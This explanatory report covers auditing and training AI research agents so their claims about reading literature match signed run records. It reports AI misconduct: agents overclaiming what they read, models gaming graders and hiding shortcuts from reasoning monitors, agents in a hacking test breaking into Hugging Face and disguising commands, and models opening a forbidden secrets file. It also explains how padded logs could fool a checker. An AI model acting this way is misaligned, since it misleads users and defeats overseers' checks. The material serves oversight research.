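A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a text. Changing a single letter changes the code, so a fingerprint can confirm that a copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the text from it.

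The reasons for dropping a result are the model's own account, but they can still be useful. If the reason given is "not a cohort study", anyone can check it against the paper.

Reading depth is hard to log automatically. The harness can count the characters it passed on, but a publisher's page may show only the abstract and two paragraphs, with no sign that the rest is missing. Text that did reach the model can also disappear later, because many harnesses compact the context when a long task fills it, replacing older material with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends logging the source and fingerprint of each segment of text that the model sees. At every compaction, the harness would also log which identifiers and instructions survived, and keep a pointer to the full transcript. Without those entries, a checker can't tell whether an agent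 still had a study's text in its context when it wrote its answer, or only a one-line summary.

### From a claim back to its evidence

A log lists events in time order, but a sceptical reader usually starts from a sentence in the report and wants to know what supports it. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose designing research agents for this kind of checking, which they call claim-level auditability. By their definition, an agent is auditable if independent reviewers can check its claims with far less effort than the agent spent producing them, using only the output, a structured record and the cited sources. An agent fails if reviewers have to rerun the work or reconstruct the reasoning from raw logs.

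The structured record is a graph. Source nodes hold a link, an excerpt and a time, reasoning nodes hold an inference, and claim nodes hold a statement and its place in the report. Links between nodes have types such as "supports" and "contradicts", and each "supports" link has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source implies the claim. Rasheed and colleagues define four measures on this graph:

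- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source. (This is unrelated to coverage of the reading material.)
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose support score passes a threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

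The paper illustrates its measures with a constructed example of four sources and three claims. An agent that links sources directly to claims scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency. One that records its reasoning and the conflicts scores 1 on all three. These scores are not test results, and the paper defines audit effort but does not measure it on anyone.

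Contradiction transparency could be the most useful of the four for survey claims, because it can expose one-sided reporting that a citation audit misses. But somebody first has to find all the conflicts among the sources. The measure also covers only sources the agent retrieved, so a negative study that the search missed wouldn't lower the score.

The reasoning nodes have a different weakness because the model writes them. Rasheed and colleagues argue that the real inference happens in the model's internal activity and is lost once the model produces the text. If so, a reasoning node can't record that inference. The node still gives the reader an argument to check against the sources, which is useful even if the model reached its conclusion some other way.

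*VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that stores evidence similarly. Each entry holds a verbatim quotation, a summary of the finding, the criterion it addresses, the web address and the search task that produced it. No model rewrites an entry once it is stored. The agent puts contradictory findings on a separate list and keeps the earlier evidence. A model still chooses each quotation, but if the harness has saved the page, a program can search it for the exact words.

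Someone who finds the words or the number in a source also needs to confirm that they refer to what the claim says they do. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by nine AI research agents and found that unsupported numbers were mostly real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for each number somewhere in the agent's files accepted almost all of these. The equivalent in a survey would be a risk figure that appears in the cited study, but for a subgroup of older nurses. A stricter checker, which traced each number to the result it was meant to describe, certified claims with high precision. Most of the claims it could not certify were also traceable, so a missing link in a record leaves a claim unverified but doesn't show that it is false.

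### Building the links afterwards with LEDGER

A separate program can build the graph for the agent. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) present one that runs beside an unmodified agent, copies its session transcript and builds a graph from the copy. They tested the approach on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The graph has three layers. The bottom layer contains trace records (messages, tool calls, results and errors), which a fixed program extracts from the transcript. If the program doesn't recognise a line, it records the gap instead of dropping the line. In the middle layer, evidence nodes group related records, such as a command and its output. In the top layer, workflow nodes group evidence nodes into phases, such as inspecting the data or validating a result. Typed links connect the nodes, showing, for example, that a file "supports" a claim or that a change is "checked by" a test.

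A reviewer can start from the final claim, follow the links to the work behind it and open the original records. In one of the two case studies, an agent added a function to a software library for analysing networks, and its first tests passed. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and ran a second test. It mentioned one passing run in its closing message, but the graph showed which test had covered which behaviour. A similar graph would help a reader check a claim like "I read the studies", because the reader wants to know which studies the AI read and how much of each.

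A language model builds the upper two layers and the links, and it can group records wrongly or mislabel a relation. Kim and colleagues therefore call the graph an audit aid, not a source of truth, and keep the underlying records one click away. They also want studies of whether the tool produces the same graph when run twice on the same session. Their two cases show what the tool displays, but no reviewers used it to look for errors.

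### Reading depth in Munin

Munin, an open-source research assistant that a laboratory can run on its own computers, records several of the fields that literature surveys need. It labels every citation in a long report to show whether it read the source's full text, abstract or only a snippet (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026, *MuninAI*). The paper gives the example of a document that cites 100 sources, 70 of which the system saw only as abstracts. Without the labels, "synthesised from 100 sources" would overstate the work, and the reader would not know which citations deserve less weight.

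The labels matter because a typical run reads only a minority of the papers it finds. Munin retrieves about 100 candidates and picks 25 to 30 to read in full. Its screening step leans towards keeping papers and logs every discarded candidate with a reason, because a wrongly discarded paper would otherwise leave no trace. A checker can then draw a random sample of the rejected papers from this log.

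Munin also records why it could not answer from a document. The document may not contain the answer, the software may have failed to extract the text, the reference may match several papers, the paper may lie outside the collection the user selected, or the system may have been unable to get it. Only the first is evidence about the literature. An agent that reports all five as "no evidence found" would present its own technical problems as a gap in the research.

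The stopping rule also leaves a record. The system keeps its plan as a list of sub-questions, each marked open, resolved or unresolvable, and normally stops when none is open. If the budget runs out first, the open questions remain on the list, and the report can include them.

Each note has fixed fields for the claim, the value, its unit, the supporting quotation, the reference and the sub-question. When two papers give different values for the same sub-question, a program can flag the conflict without another call to a model. After the AI answers, other programs flag any cited paper or web address that appears in none of the tool results. This catches invented sources, but it misses sources that appear in the results and that the AI never read.

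These safeguards don't prevent misreading. Munin's reading agent has to quote the exact sentence behind an answer or report that it found none, but in about 9% of its positive answers it misinterpreted a real sentence it had quoted, though the reader can at least see that sentence. Fischer and colleagues' main tests measured answer accuracy, abstention and invented citations, so they don't show how much the depth labels help readers.

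### What PARIS keeps for each PRISMA item

Agents in PARIS, the multi-agent review system, communicate only through saved files, and the lead agent checks that each file exists before the next step starts. Cruz and colleagues matched these files to the items of PRISMA 2020. The table shows the matches most relevant to a claim to have surveyed the evidence.

| PRISMA item | What PARIS keeps | Support, by its developers' rating |
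|---|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria (5) | Scope of the question and the criteria applied | Full |
| Sources (6) | Each source, whether the connection worked, and the date | Full |
| Search strategy (7) | Every query address word for word, with counts | Full |
| Selection process (8) | A relevance score and one-sentence reason per record; people decide only borderline cases | Partial |
| Data collection (9) | Sentences extracted from full texts and model summaries, with no human check | Partial |
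| Risk of bias (11 and 18) | Nothing | None |
| Study selection (16) | A decision log with a reason for every exclusion, and a flow diagram | Full |
| Protocol (24) | A time-stamped plan, but no registration | Partial |

Cruz and colleagues based these ratings on the agents' instructions, but their audit of two runs shows how far an agent can stray from them. In the second run, the number of accepted papers was 114 in the screening agent's summary, 117 in its table of topics, 125 in its decision log and 123 in the final dataset. The researchers found these discrepancies by comparing the files, after the AI reviewer that checked the manuscript had missed them.

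The same run shows why a record needs the text itself as well as its label. The field for abstracts contained one-sentence paraphrases of 43 to 109 characters, because a web tool had cut off its responses and the agent had summarised what was left. Every later step, including the screening, treated these paraphrases as abstracts. A program that checked their length would have caught the problem.

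A recorded approval can be just as misleading. The run's tracker recorded that the user had approved the outline, while the outline file still had the status "awaiting conductor approval". In the other run, the researcher twice told the lead agent to make the decisions that PARIS reserves for a person. The agent decided 72 borderline cases and logged a reason for each, but the software does not distinguish delegated decisions from human ones. A record of selection should therefore show who made each decision.

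Cruz and colleagues advise users to "audit the artifacts, not the summaries". Their saved files made the deviations detectable but did not prevent them, because the system checked only that each file existed. In the first run, the counts stayed consistent across the screening files when the lead agent recalculated them from the decision logs at every step. But that run's flow diagram omitted the number of papers the system had sought and failed to obtain, although PARIS rates its support for that item as full.

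### Correcting "I reviewed 80 studies"

A reader needs those numbers to judge a common kind of claim. Suppose an agent answers the question about night shifts and diabetes and adds, "I reviewed 80 studies." The run record shows that it sought 80 papers and obtained the full text of 41, only the abstracts of 33, and no text from the other 6.

| What reached the model | Papers | What the agent can say |
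|---|---:|---|
| The full text | 41 | "I read 41 in full" |
| The abstract only | 33 | "I read the abstracts of 33" |
| Nothing beyond the search result | 6 | "I could not obtain 6" |
| Total sought | 80 | |

The three groups account for every paper (41 + 33 + 6 = 80), so nothing is missing. "Reviewed" is false for the six papers the agent never obtained, and it overstates what the agent did with the 33 abstracts. "Studies" is also doubtful, since the record counts papers. The agent was entitled to write:

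"I looked for 80 papers on this question. I read 41 in full, read only the abstracts of 33, and could not obtain the other 6."

A shorter version, "I read 41 papers in full and 33 abstracts", would be true but would hide the six that looked relevant enough to seek. If subagents did the reading and passed on summaries, the agent should include that in the sentence. It should not claim to have found all the relevant papers.

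The correction also limits what the agent can claim in the rest of the report. If it writes that the studies adjusted for body weight, it can support this from the full text for 41 of them, but for the other 33 it can do so only where the abstract mentions the adjustment.

The harness can write this sentence instead of the model, counting the papers in each group and filling the numbers into a template, so the model can't report 41 papers as 80.

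### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can make the log match any claim. It can also leave a misleading record without intending to deceive anyone. In one PARIS run, the user interrupted the translation agent after it had rewritten the list of retrieved papers but before it had written its report, so the list had changed with no explanation. A harness that writes the log where the agent can't access it prevents both accidents and cover-ups.

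*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) shows how signing can do part of this job. After running a search, the harness writes a receipt with the time, the number of results, and fingerprints of the request and the output. It signs the receipt with an HMAC, a code computed from its contents and a secret key. The model sees the output and the receipt's number but never the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a search that did not happen.

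When the model writes its answer, it attaches a receipt number to each factual claim and labels the claim as, for example, a direct result or an inference. A program looks up the receipt, checks its signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts. "I found no trials" passes only if the search returned zero results. About 8% to 15% of responses lacked the labels, depending on the model, and the program treats those responses as unsupported.

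Basu tested the method on 1,200 simulated answers with planted errors and 600 without. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that nothing was found and 87.6% of wrong counts. It caught fewer inferences presented as facts (82.3%) and fewer citations of pages the agent had never fetched (78.4%). It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their rates average 87%. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the ones agents make on their own.

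Basu states that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the signed string in the paper doesn't include the count. The string does include a fingerprint of the output, so a checker with a saved copy of the output could confirm that it matches and recount the results.

Verifying an HMAC takes the same key that creates it, so an outsider who can check a receipt can also forge one. A public-key signature avoids this because the company signs with a private key and anyone can verify with the public one.

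Signing individual receipts doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted a few. For that, a log can chain its entries together:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint stored with the previous entry, and *H* computes a fingerprint of the two joined. Altering or removing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which a program recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

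Someone who controls the whole log can still rewrite it from the beginning and recalculate every fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own design, which records an agent's actions outside the agent's environment. The remedy is to deposit the latest fingerprint somewhere the operator can't change it, such as a public append-only log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain for this purpose, and points out that if the operator runs the tamper-evident log, a checker still has to trust the operator. Anyone who buys a research agent from the company that also keeps its logs is in this position.

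An outside deposit proves that nobody changed the record later, but not that it was accurate or complete to begin with. A company could log a search that never ran, and a tool that bypasses the logging software leaves no entry. Kim and colleagues note that the hooks they used in Codex may not catch every kind of tool call, so they also keep the full transcript.

Protection against tampering seems to be rare. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of tamper-evident records. For a casual question, a log that the agent can't edit is probably enough. Depositing the record with an outside party makes more sense when a company could gain from changing it, as in a dispute over medical or legal advice.

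### Whether records help people find errors

The best evidence comes from data analysis. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves every query, result and version of the code during a long research project. A separate AI, the audit agent, can search these records, trace a claim and rerun an analysis.

The researchers planted errors in claims and had an audit agent look for them in the system's records. The agent's F1 score was 96.5%. They then gave some people access to the agent and others only the paper and code. The share of reported findings that matched a planted error was nine times as high among people with the agent, and scientists working with it found 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the work by hand.

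These are large effects, but the people with the audit agent had both a better record and an AI to search it, so the comparison doesn't show how much the record contributed. A log of that size might have been little use to someone reading it without help. The errors were also planted, and tracing a statistic to code is a different task from judging whether an agent read a study.

The audit agent found one real error. The system had gained access to test data while developing a model, which would have inflated its score. The researchers located the round in which this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, closed the loophole and reran the affected work. With only the final paper, they would have had to start again or guess how far the problem had spread.

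Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on literature surveys. None of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues catalogued tests the complete chain from an agent's sources and actions to its conclusions.

### Text that reached the model but did no work

Even a complete log can't show that the model used the text it received. Wang and colleagues distinguish a document's influence on an answer from its support for that answer. A document can influence an answer without supporting it, as when a false note leads an agent to take an action, and it can support an answer that the model had already produced from memory. They label a link a "candidate", meaning that the source may have contributed, when the record shows only that text flowed from the source towards a claim.

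This objection limits what a log can prove, but logs are still useful. If an agent claims "I read 41 papers in full", a log can show that it didn't. A log can't show whether the agent's conclusion rests on those papers, which is a stronger claim. But a reader often doesn't need to know which passage caused the agent to write a sentence, provided that the passages it saw support the sentence and the report includes the ones that don't.

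### Changing pages and private documents

Web pages change, so a checker who opens a cited link may not see what the agent saw. Basu's weakest result, on invented sources, came from fetching pages again, which can fail because the page has changed or the site blocks the request. A saved copy solves this, but a fingerprint is a poor substitute on the open web, because a new advertisement or footer date changes it just as a rewritten conclusion does.

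Publishers may not allow a company to pass on saved copies of paywalled papers, and a user's own documents may be confidential. The log can instead store a fingerprint of each file, with the text kept elsewhere or not at all. A checker with legitimate access to the same file can then confirm that it matches the fingerprint. *Soei* (2026) takes this approach for teams of coding agents, with a ledger that holds no content.

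*aiAuthZ* handles old private data by encrypting the content and computing the chain from fingerprints of it. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content but keeps the entry. The chain still verifies and the log still shows that the event took place, but nobody can check a claim against the text anymore. A company could also let an outside auditor inspect the private copies and publish only the result. This protects the documents, but the user then has to trust the auditor.

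### Cost and length

Keeping the record takes little storage or processing time. A typical research task involves about a megabyte of text, based on Google's estimate of the input. Basu's checks add less than 15 milliseconds to a response, and the prototype in *Soei* verified about 126,000 log entries per second.

Building a graph of claims and evidence costs more because a model has to judge each link. Rasheed and colleagues argue that checking by hand afterwards costs even more. That is plausible for a report that someone will use to choose a treatment, but much of their evidence that graphs save money comes from systems that use them to improve an agent's memory or answers, not to audit the agent. For a quick question, the plain log and a note of how much of each source was read would usually be enough.

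Length is a bigger problem than storage, since hardly anyone will read a megabyte of log to check one answer. Programs can check the whole log mechanically by counting the searches, confirming that each quotation appears in the saved text and comparing the claim of "41 in full" with the entries. People or stronger models can then check a random sample for questions of judgment, such as whether a passage supports a claim.

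If a report contains 300 cited claims and one in ten misrepresents its source, a checker who reads the passages behind 29 random claims has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad claim. If only one of the 300 were wrong, the same sample would have about a 10% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch careless work, but it is likely to miss a single decisive error, so a checker should also read the passages behind the main conclusion.

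The checker has to choose which entries to sample, and only after the harness has sealed the record. An agent that chose the entries itself, or knew them in advance, could take care over those and neglect the rest.

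## Training models not to claim research they did not do

Developers can use run records during training as well as afterwards. They train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. A grader that sees only the report may reward a false claim to have surveyed the evidence, but one that also compares the report with the run record can withhold the reward.

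### How a grader can teach overclaiming

Suppose a developer trains a research agent on the question about night shifts and diabetes. The agent reads 80 papers in one attempt and 12 in another, but both times it reports that it reviewed 80 studies. A grader that sees only the two reports will probably score them about equally, unless the answer is clearly missing something because of the unread papers. In a third attempt, the agent reads 12 papers and says so, and a grader looking for thorough work gives it a lower score. After thousands of attempts like these, the agent has learned that claiming to have reviewed 80 studies raises its score much more than reading them does.

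OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a similar explanation. Models may learn to trick fallible graders because attempts that look successful earn a high reward, although some deceptive habits may come from earlier training text. Smyth and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes making them less honest. An experiment on DeepSeek v4 Pro, described in *why do models task game*, is consistent with this. Whether the model gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether partial success earned points.

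A model's honesty can change during training even when the reward ignores it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, rewarding only correct answers. Each run started from a version that already admitted many of its failures. The share of puzzles solved ended between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In one test, they saved a model halfway through training and continued from there ten times, changing only the random sampling. The final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen little difference between these models.

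The same researchers trained the model to use a polite phrase. When nothing in the prompt determined its use, the phrase's frequency after further training ranged from 0% to 90%. When they tied it to an explicit marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Most of the models were small, but the result is a good reason to give a model a definite rule for reporting its work and to score it on that rule.

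### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

OpenAI tried this with GPT-5 in 2025, in response to the false claims o3 had made about its work. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were programming jobs with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as a missing network connection or a workload far too large to finish. In others, the model needed a web browser or another tool that OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors. A third group lacked essential input, such as the image a question was about.

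OpenAI then compared the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering with o3.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deceptive responses on programming tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses to questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Recall on AbstentionBench, a test of declining unanswerable questions (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

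On the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks, deception fell by 64% to 90%. The improvement was modest on AbstentionBench, which came from other researchers. The model may have learned to handle the kinds of failure it had practised on more than it learned to admit ignorance in general, though the tests also differ in what they measure. GPT-5 also differed from o3 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training.

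In conversations representative of ordinary use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, more often deciding against citing sources when its instructions required them, although in many of these cases it had no relevant source to cite.

The problem persisted after this remedy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) still tracks these categories and adds two that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1, including "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, often gave misleading reports in OverclaimBench, although newer models have improved on some of OpenAI's own tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

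The gap may arise partly because a model can learn to admit that it couldn't do something without learning to admit that it didn't. In OpenAI's training tasks, something was missing, broken or too big, whereas in OverclaimBench the agent stopped reading even though every file was available. A research agent that leaves most of its search results unopened could also have kept reading, so its training should include long tasks that it could finish but often doesn't.

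### How much an honest partial report should earn

Simple arithmetic shows what the grader has to get right. Suppose a finished and truthfully reported review earns 1 minus the effort *k*. Effort stands for anything in training that discourages work, such as a penalty for long runs. A false claim to have finished earns 1 if the grader misses it and loses *c* if the grader catches it, which happens with probability *p*. An honest report of partial work earns *d* after subtracting its effort.

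The developer wants finishing to pay better than admitting partial work, and admitting partial work to pay better than lying about it:

$$(1-p) - pc \;<\; d \;<\; 1-k$$

With *c* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, finishing earns 0.5 and a false claim earns 1 − 2*p* on average. If *d* is 0.4, the grader has to catch more than 30% of false claims. The table uses these illustrative values.

| Chance of catching a false claim | Average reward for a false claim | Best choice if the model can finish | Best choice if it can't |
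|---:|---:|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | Lie | Lie |
| 27% | 0.46 | Finish | Lie |
| 40% | 0.20 | Finish | Admit it |

The model in the middle row does honest work on every task within its ability and lies about the rest, so a developer who tested it only on reviews it could manage would conclude that the training had worked.

If honest partial work earned no reward, the grader would have to catch more than half of all false claims. Rewarding it therefore reduces the need for a good grader, but too large a reward encourages the model to stop early. At *d* = 0.6, admitting partial work earns more than finishing, so the model does best by reading three abstracts, accurately reporting that, and stopping. The user learns almost nothing from such a report. No single value of *d* suits reviews of every length. Even at *d* = 0.4, the same problem arises if the review is longer and *k* rises to 0.7, because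 finishing then earns only 0.3.

Small models do learn to give up in this way. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained one on school mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers and a guaranteed reward for "I don't know". The model initially answered about 70% of the problems correctly, so their theory predicts that it will give up once the reward for "I don't know" exceeds about 70% of the reward for a correct answer. When they set the guaranteed reward high enough, the model ended every run answering at most a fifth of the problems.

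They also trained two models to judge computer programs. The verdict "correct" earned a reward without being checked, while "buggy" earned one only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. Across all their experiments, no run ended in habitual bluffing if the checked verdict initially earned more reward on average than the unchecked one. But when "buggy" earned three times as much as "correct", both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A model rewarded too much for admitting gaps might similarly report gaps that don't exist.

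Rewarding the agent in proportion to the work it does would avoid idleness. If an honest report on a share *x* of the papers earns *x*, minus the effort of reading them, reading more always increases the net reward as long as *k* is below 1. But the less the agent has read, the more it gains by lying. With *c* = 1, honesty has a higher expected reward than a false claim of completion only if *p* exceeds (1 − *x*)/2. An agent that has read 80% of the papers will be honest if the grader catches more than 10% of false claims, but one that has read 12 papers out of 80 needs a grader that catches more than 42.5%. It would make sense to check most often when the log shows the least reading.

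### Penalties that teach concealment

The chance of catching a false claim also depends on what the model does to avoid it. An agent could fetch all 80 papers in a loop and ignore them, so that a careless grader would find support in the log for "I reviewed 80 studies". Suppose this costs the agent *h* and lowers its chance of getting caught from *p* to *q*. Concealment then pays better than an open false claim when:

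$$(p-q)(1+c) > h$$

This is a version of a condition that Hochberg (2026) derives in *Fixed or just hidden?* from a model of training as a form of natural selection. Suppose a grader catches 60% of open false claims but only 10% of concealed ones, and concealment reduces the reward by 0.1. With *c* = 1, the average reward is −0.2 for an open false claim and 0.7 for a concealed one, compared with 0.5 for finishing the work. Raising the penalty increases the advantage of concealment over an open lie. A large enough penalty would deter both, but in Hochberg's main example it has to exceed 8.7 times the reward, and it works only if the grader flags concealed false claims more often than honest work.

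Hochberg shows that rewarding honest reports of failure can displace concealed cheating if the reward is higher than what the cheating earns. The developer then has to check a sample of these reports, because a model could declare a manageable task impossible. The reward may work better if it is in place from the start of training. When he introduced it together with the penalty in simulations of a single network, honest reports failed to displace concealed cheating in about half of the runs with one training method and in all runs with another. Rewarding honest reports from the start prevented this failure in nearly all runs. These results come from a mathematical model and simple simulations, and nobody has tested the mathematical model's main conditions on language models.

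Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, reaches a similar conclusion and warns that more training can make a model better at evading its monitor. But penalties don't always backfire. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which developers of coding models had used probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. He looked for models that passed the visible test but failed many of the hidden ones. He found them in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and in 13 of 90 with the strongest penalty.

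A low deception score was still weak evidence of good behaviour. Of the 67 runs that passed both the trained model's probe and a check using the original model, 33 had a gap of more than ten percentage points between visible and full test results. Hochberg recommends keeping an independent monitor out of training and comparing its findings with the training monitor's. For survey claims, people could reread a sample of logs and reports that were not used to calculate the reward.

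### Computing the reward from a signed record

Graders that read the log should catch far more false claims than graders that read only the report. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) presents a set of training tasks built on this idea. The agent can act only through channels that the software records, and a program the agent cannot reach signs each command and attempt to use the network. After the task, a verifier computes the reward from the signed record and the final state of the files and services. It never uses the agent's own account as evidence of what happened.

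In one task, the agent writes a small software library that comes with 17 tests. One test fails for every correct solution because its data file contains a mistake. The agent has to report the last test run on the finished code and whether it passed, so the honest answer is "failed". The verifier compares the report with the signed result and reruns the test checks. An agent gets full marks if it makes no improper fixes and reports the failure, and no marks if it claims a pass without a valid run.

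Ghosh also tests the graders before using them. Each grader must give full marks to two honest solutions and zero to a set of scripted cheats, which total 40 across the released tasks. The cheats include reporting a pass without running the tests, relying on a run of older code, and replacing the test program with a fake. Four of them hedge, either by leaving out the required statement or by claiming every outcome at once. A grader for literature surveys should likewise give zero to a hedge such as "I reviewed some or all of the relevant studies".

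Claude Opus 5.5 passed the library task in all 16 attempts. In another task, three Claude models had to replace a leaked access key without opening a file that held other services' secrets. They opened the file in 11 of 24 attempts, usually while searching the whole folder for leftover copies of the key. A grader that looked only at the final result would have missed this. When Ghosh restated the rule at that step and added that filtering the search output didn't make opening the file acceptable, the models opened it in 0 of 24 attempts.

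Ghosh got these results from existing models and did not train one on the rewards, so the study doesn't show that the rewards reduce overclaiming. He warns that a model trained against the graders may find flaws that ordinary use doesn't reveal. A review in November 2026 had already found one, which let an agent tailor its code to the faulty data file. The verifier checks only the required lines of the report, so the agent isn't penalized for a false sentence anywhere else.

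Another weakness of the default reward is that a model that can't finish a task gains nothing by telling the truth, even with a perfect grader. A small Qwen model failed the library task in all three attempts and reported its results honestly, but it earned zero, the same as the models that cheated. In the terms used above, *d* and *c* are both zero. Ghosh releases the parts of each score separately so that developers can add credit for honest reports on unfinished work.

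A similar environment for literature surveys would require the agent to report how many papers it read in full, how many it read only as abstracts and how many it couldn't obtain. The verifier would check these counts against the signed log. Some tasks should include truncated pages, missing papers or more documents than the budget allows, so that the agent can't learn a stock sentence that is correct for every task. The scripted cheats could include naming a database that the agent never queried and counting abstracts as full papers.

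This design is a proposal, and an agent could still game it by loading papers it doesn't use. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a reward for search agents that compares the answer with the retrieved passages and penalises redundant searches. Such a reward would give an agent less to gain from loading unused papers. But complicated rewards cause problems of their own, and in one of Verma's training runs the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

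An agent that expects someone to check its record may also try to alter it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would audit their transcripts, and Hochberg reports that they disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. OpenAI said none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. OpenAI is now changing its graders to also credit a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking about unclear instructions or stopping without doing harm.

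### Leaving the written reasoning alone

A model's written reasoning sometimes contains an admission such as "I only have the abstract, but I'll describe the study anyway." Penalising such admissions to discourage overclaiming can backfire, and a case that Google disclosed in October 2026 shows why. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

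Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Measuring progress by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would therefore have given the false impression that training had greatly reduced shortcuts.

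In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. That makes the penalty a likely cause, although two runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, according to Hochberg, OpenAI lets attempts flagged by its misalignment monitors keep their reward, because penalising them might teach the model to hide.

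A model's reasoning can become misleading even when training doesn't penalise the reasoning directly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a standard term to the reward that discourages a model from drifting far from its starting behaviour. The model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the task. Feng and colleagues applied a similar term only to failed attempts and got a better result. The term made admissions of failure much more consistent across training runs, probably because their starting model already admitted failure. It also lowered the share of puzzles that their smallest models solved.

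The safer course for survey claims is to penalise false statements in the final report and leave the reasoning ungraded. The harness's log can establish that the agent read only an abstract, so the grader doesn't need to find an admission in the reasoning. Human graders and AI judges also have to avoid marking down a final report for disclosing that the agent read only an abstract. Otherwise they would reintroduce the penalty that Google applied by accident, this time in the part of the output that users see.

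### How far honesty training carries over

Nobody can train a research agent on every kind of survey users will request, so honest reporting has to carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), which describes Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped when used for training, as did stories about AIs that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's results on that test but not on separate audits.

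If this applies to survey claims, a developer should supplement drills in which the model counts the papers it read, for example by having the model explain why a reader needs an accurate account, or advise a research assistant who is tempted to describe an abstract as a full paper. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments concerned ethical dilemmas, and writing "I reviewed the literature" rarely feels like one. A model may write the phrase out of habit when nothing in the task prompts it to consider whether the claim is honest.

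Other evidence is less encouraging. Hochberg describes an earlier Anthropic study in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks and developed wider problems. After standard safety training, they behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when working as agents. Baum argues that a model which can tell safety training from task training may learn to follow the rules only in safety training. A developer should therefore test survey claims in the finished product, on long tasks unlike those used in training and without any sign that the test is about honesty.

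Researchers are also trying to measure which parts of training make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for this and tests it on several training setups. The framework might eventually help a developer find out whether overclaiming grows because of a careless grader, an effort penalty or something else.

### The behaviour to train

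The incentives and experiments suggest five habits. Only some of them have direct evidence behind them.

| Habit | Example for the night-shift question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| State only what the record supports | "I read 41 papers in full and 33 abstracts" | Ghosh tested graders that compare reports with records; training on them for surveys is a proposal |
| Separate recall from search | "I didn't search for this, so it may be out of date" | OpenAI trained models to admit that tools had failed; labelling the parts of a mixed answer is a proposal |
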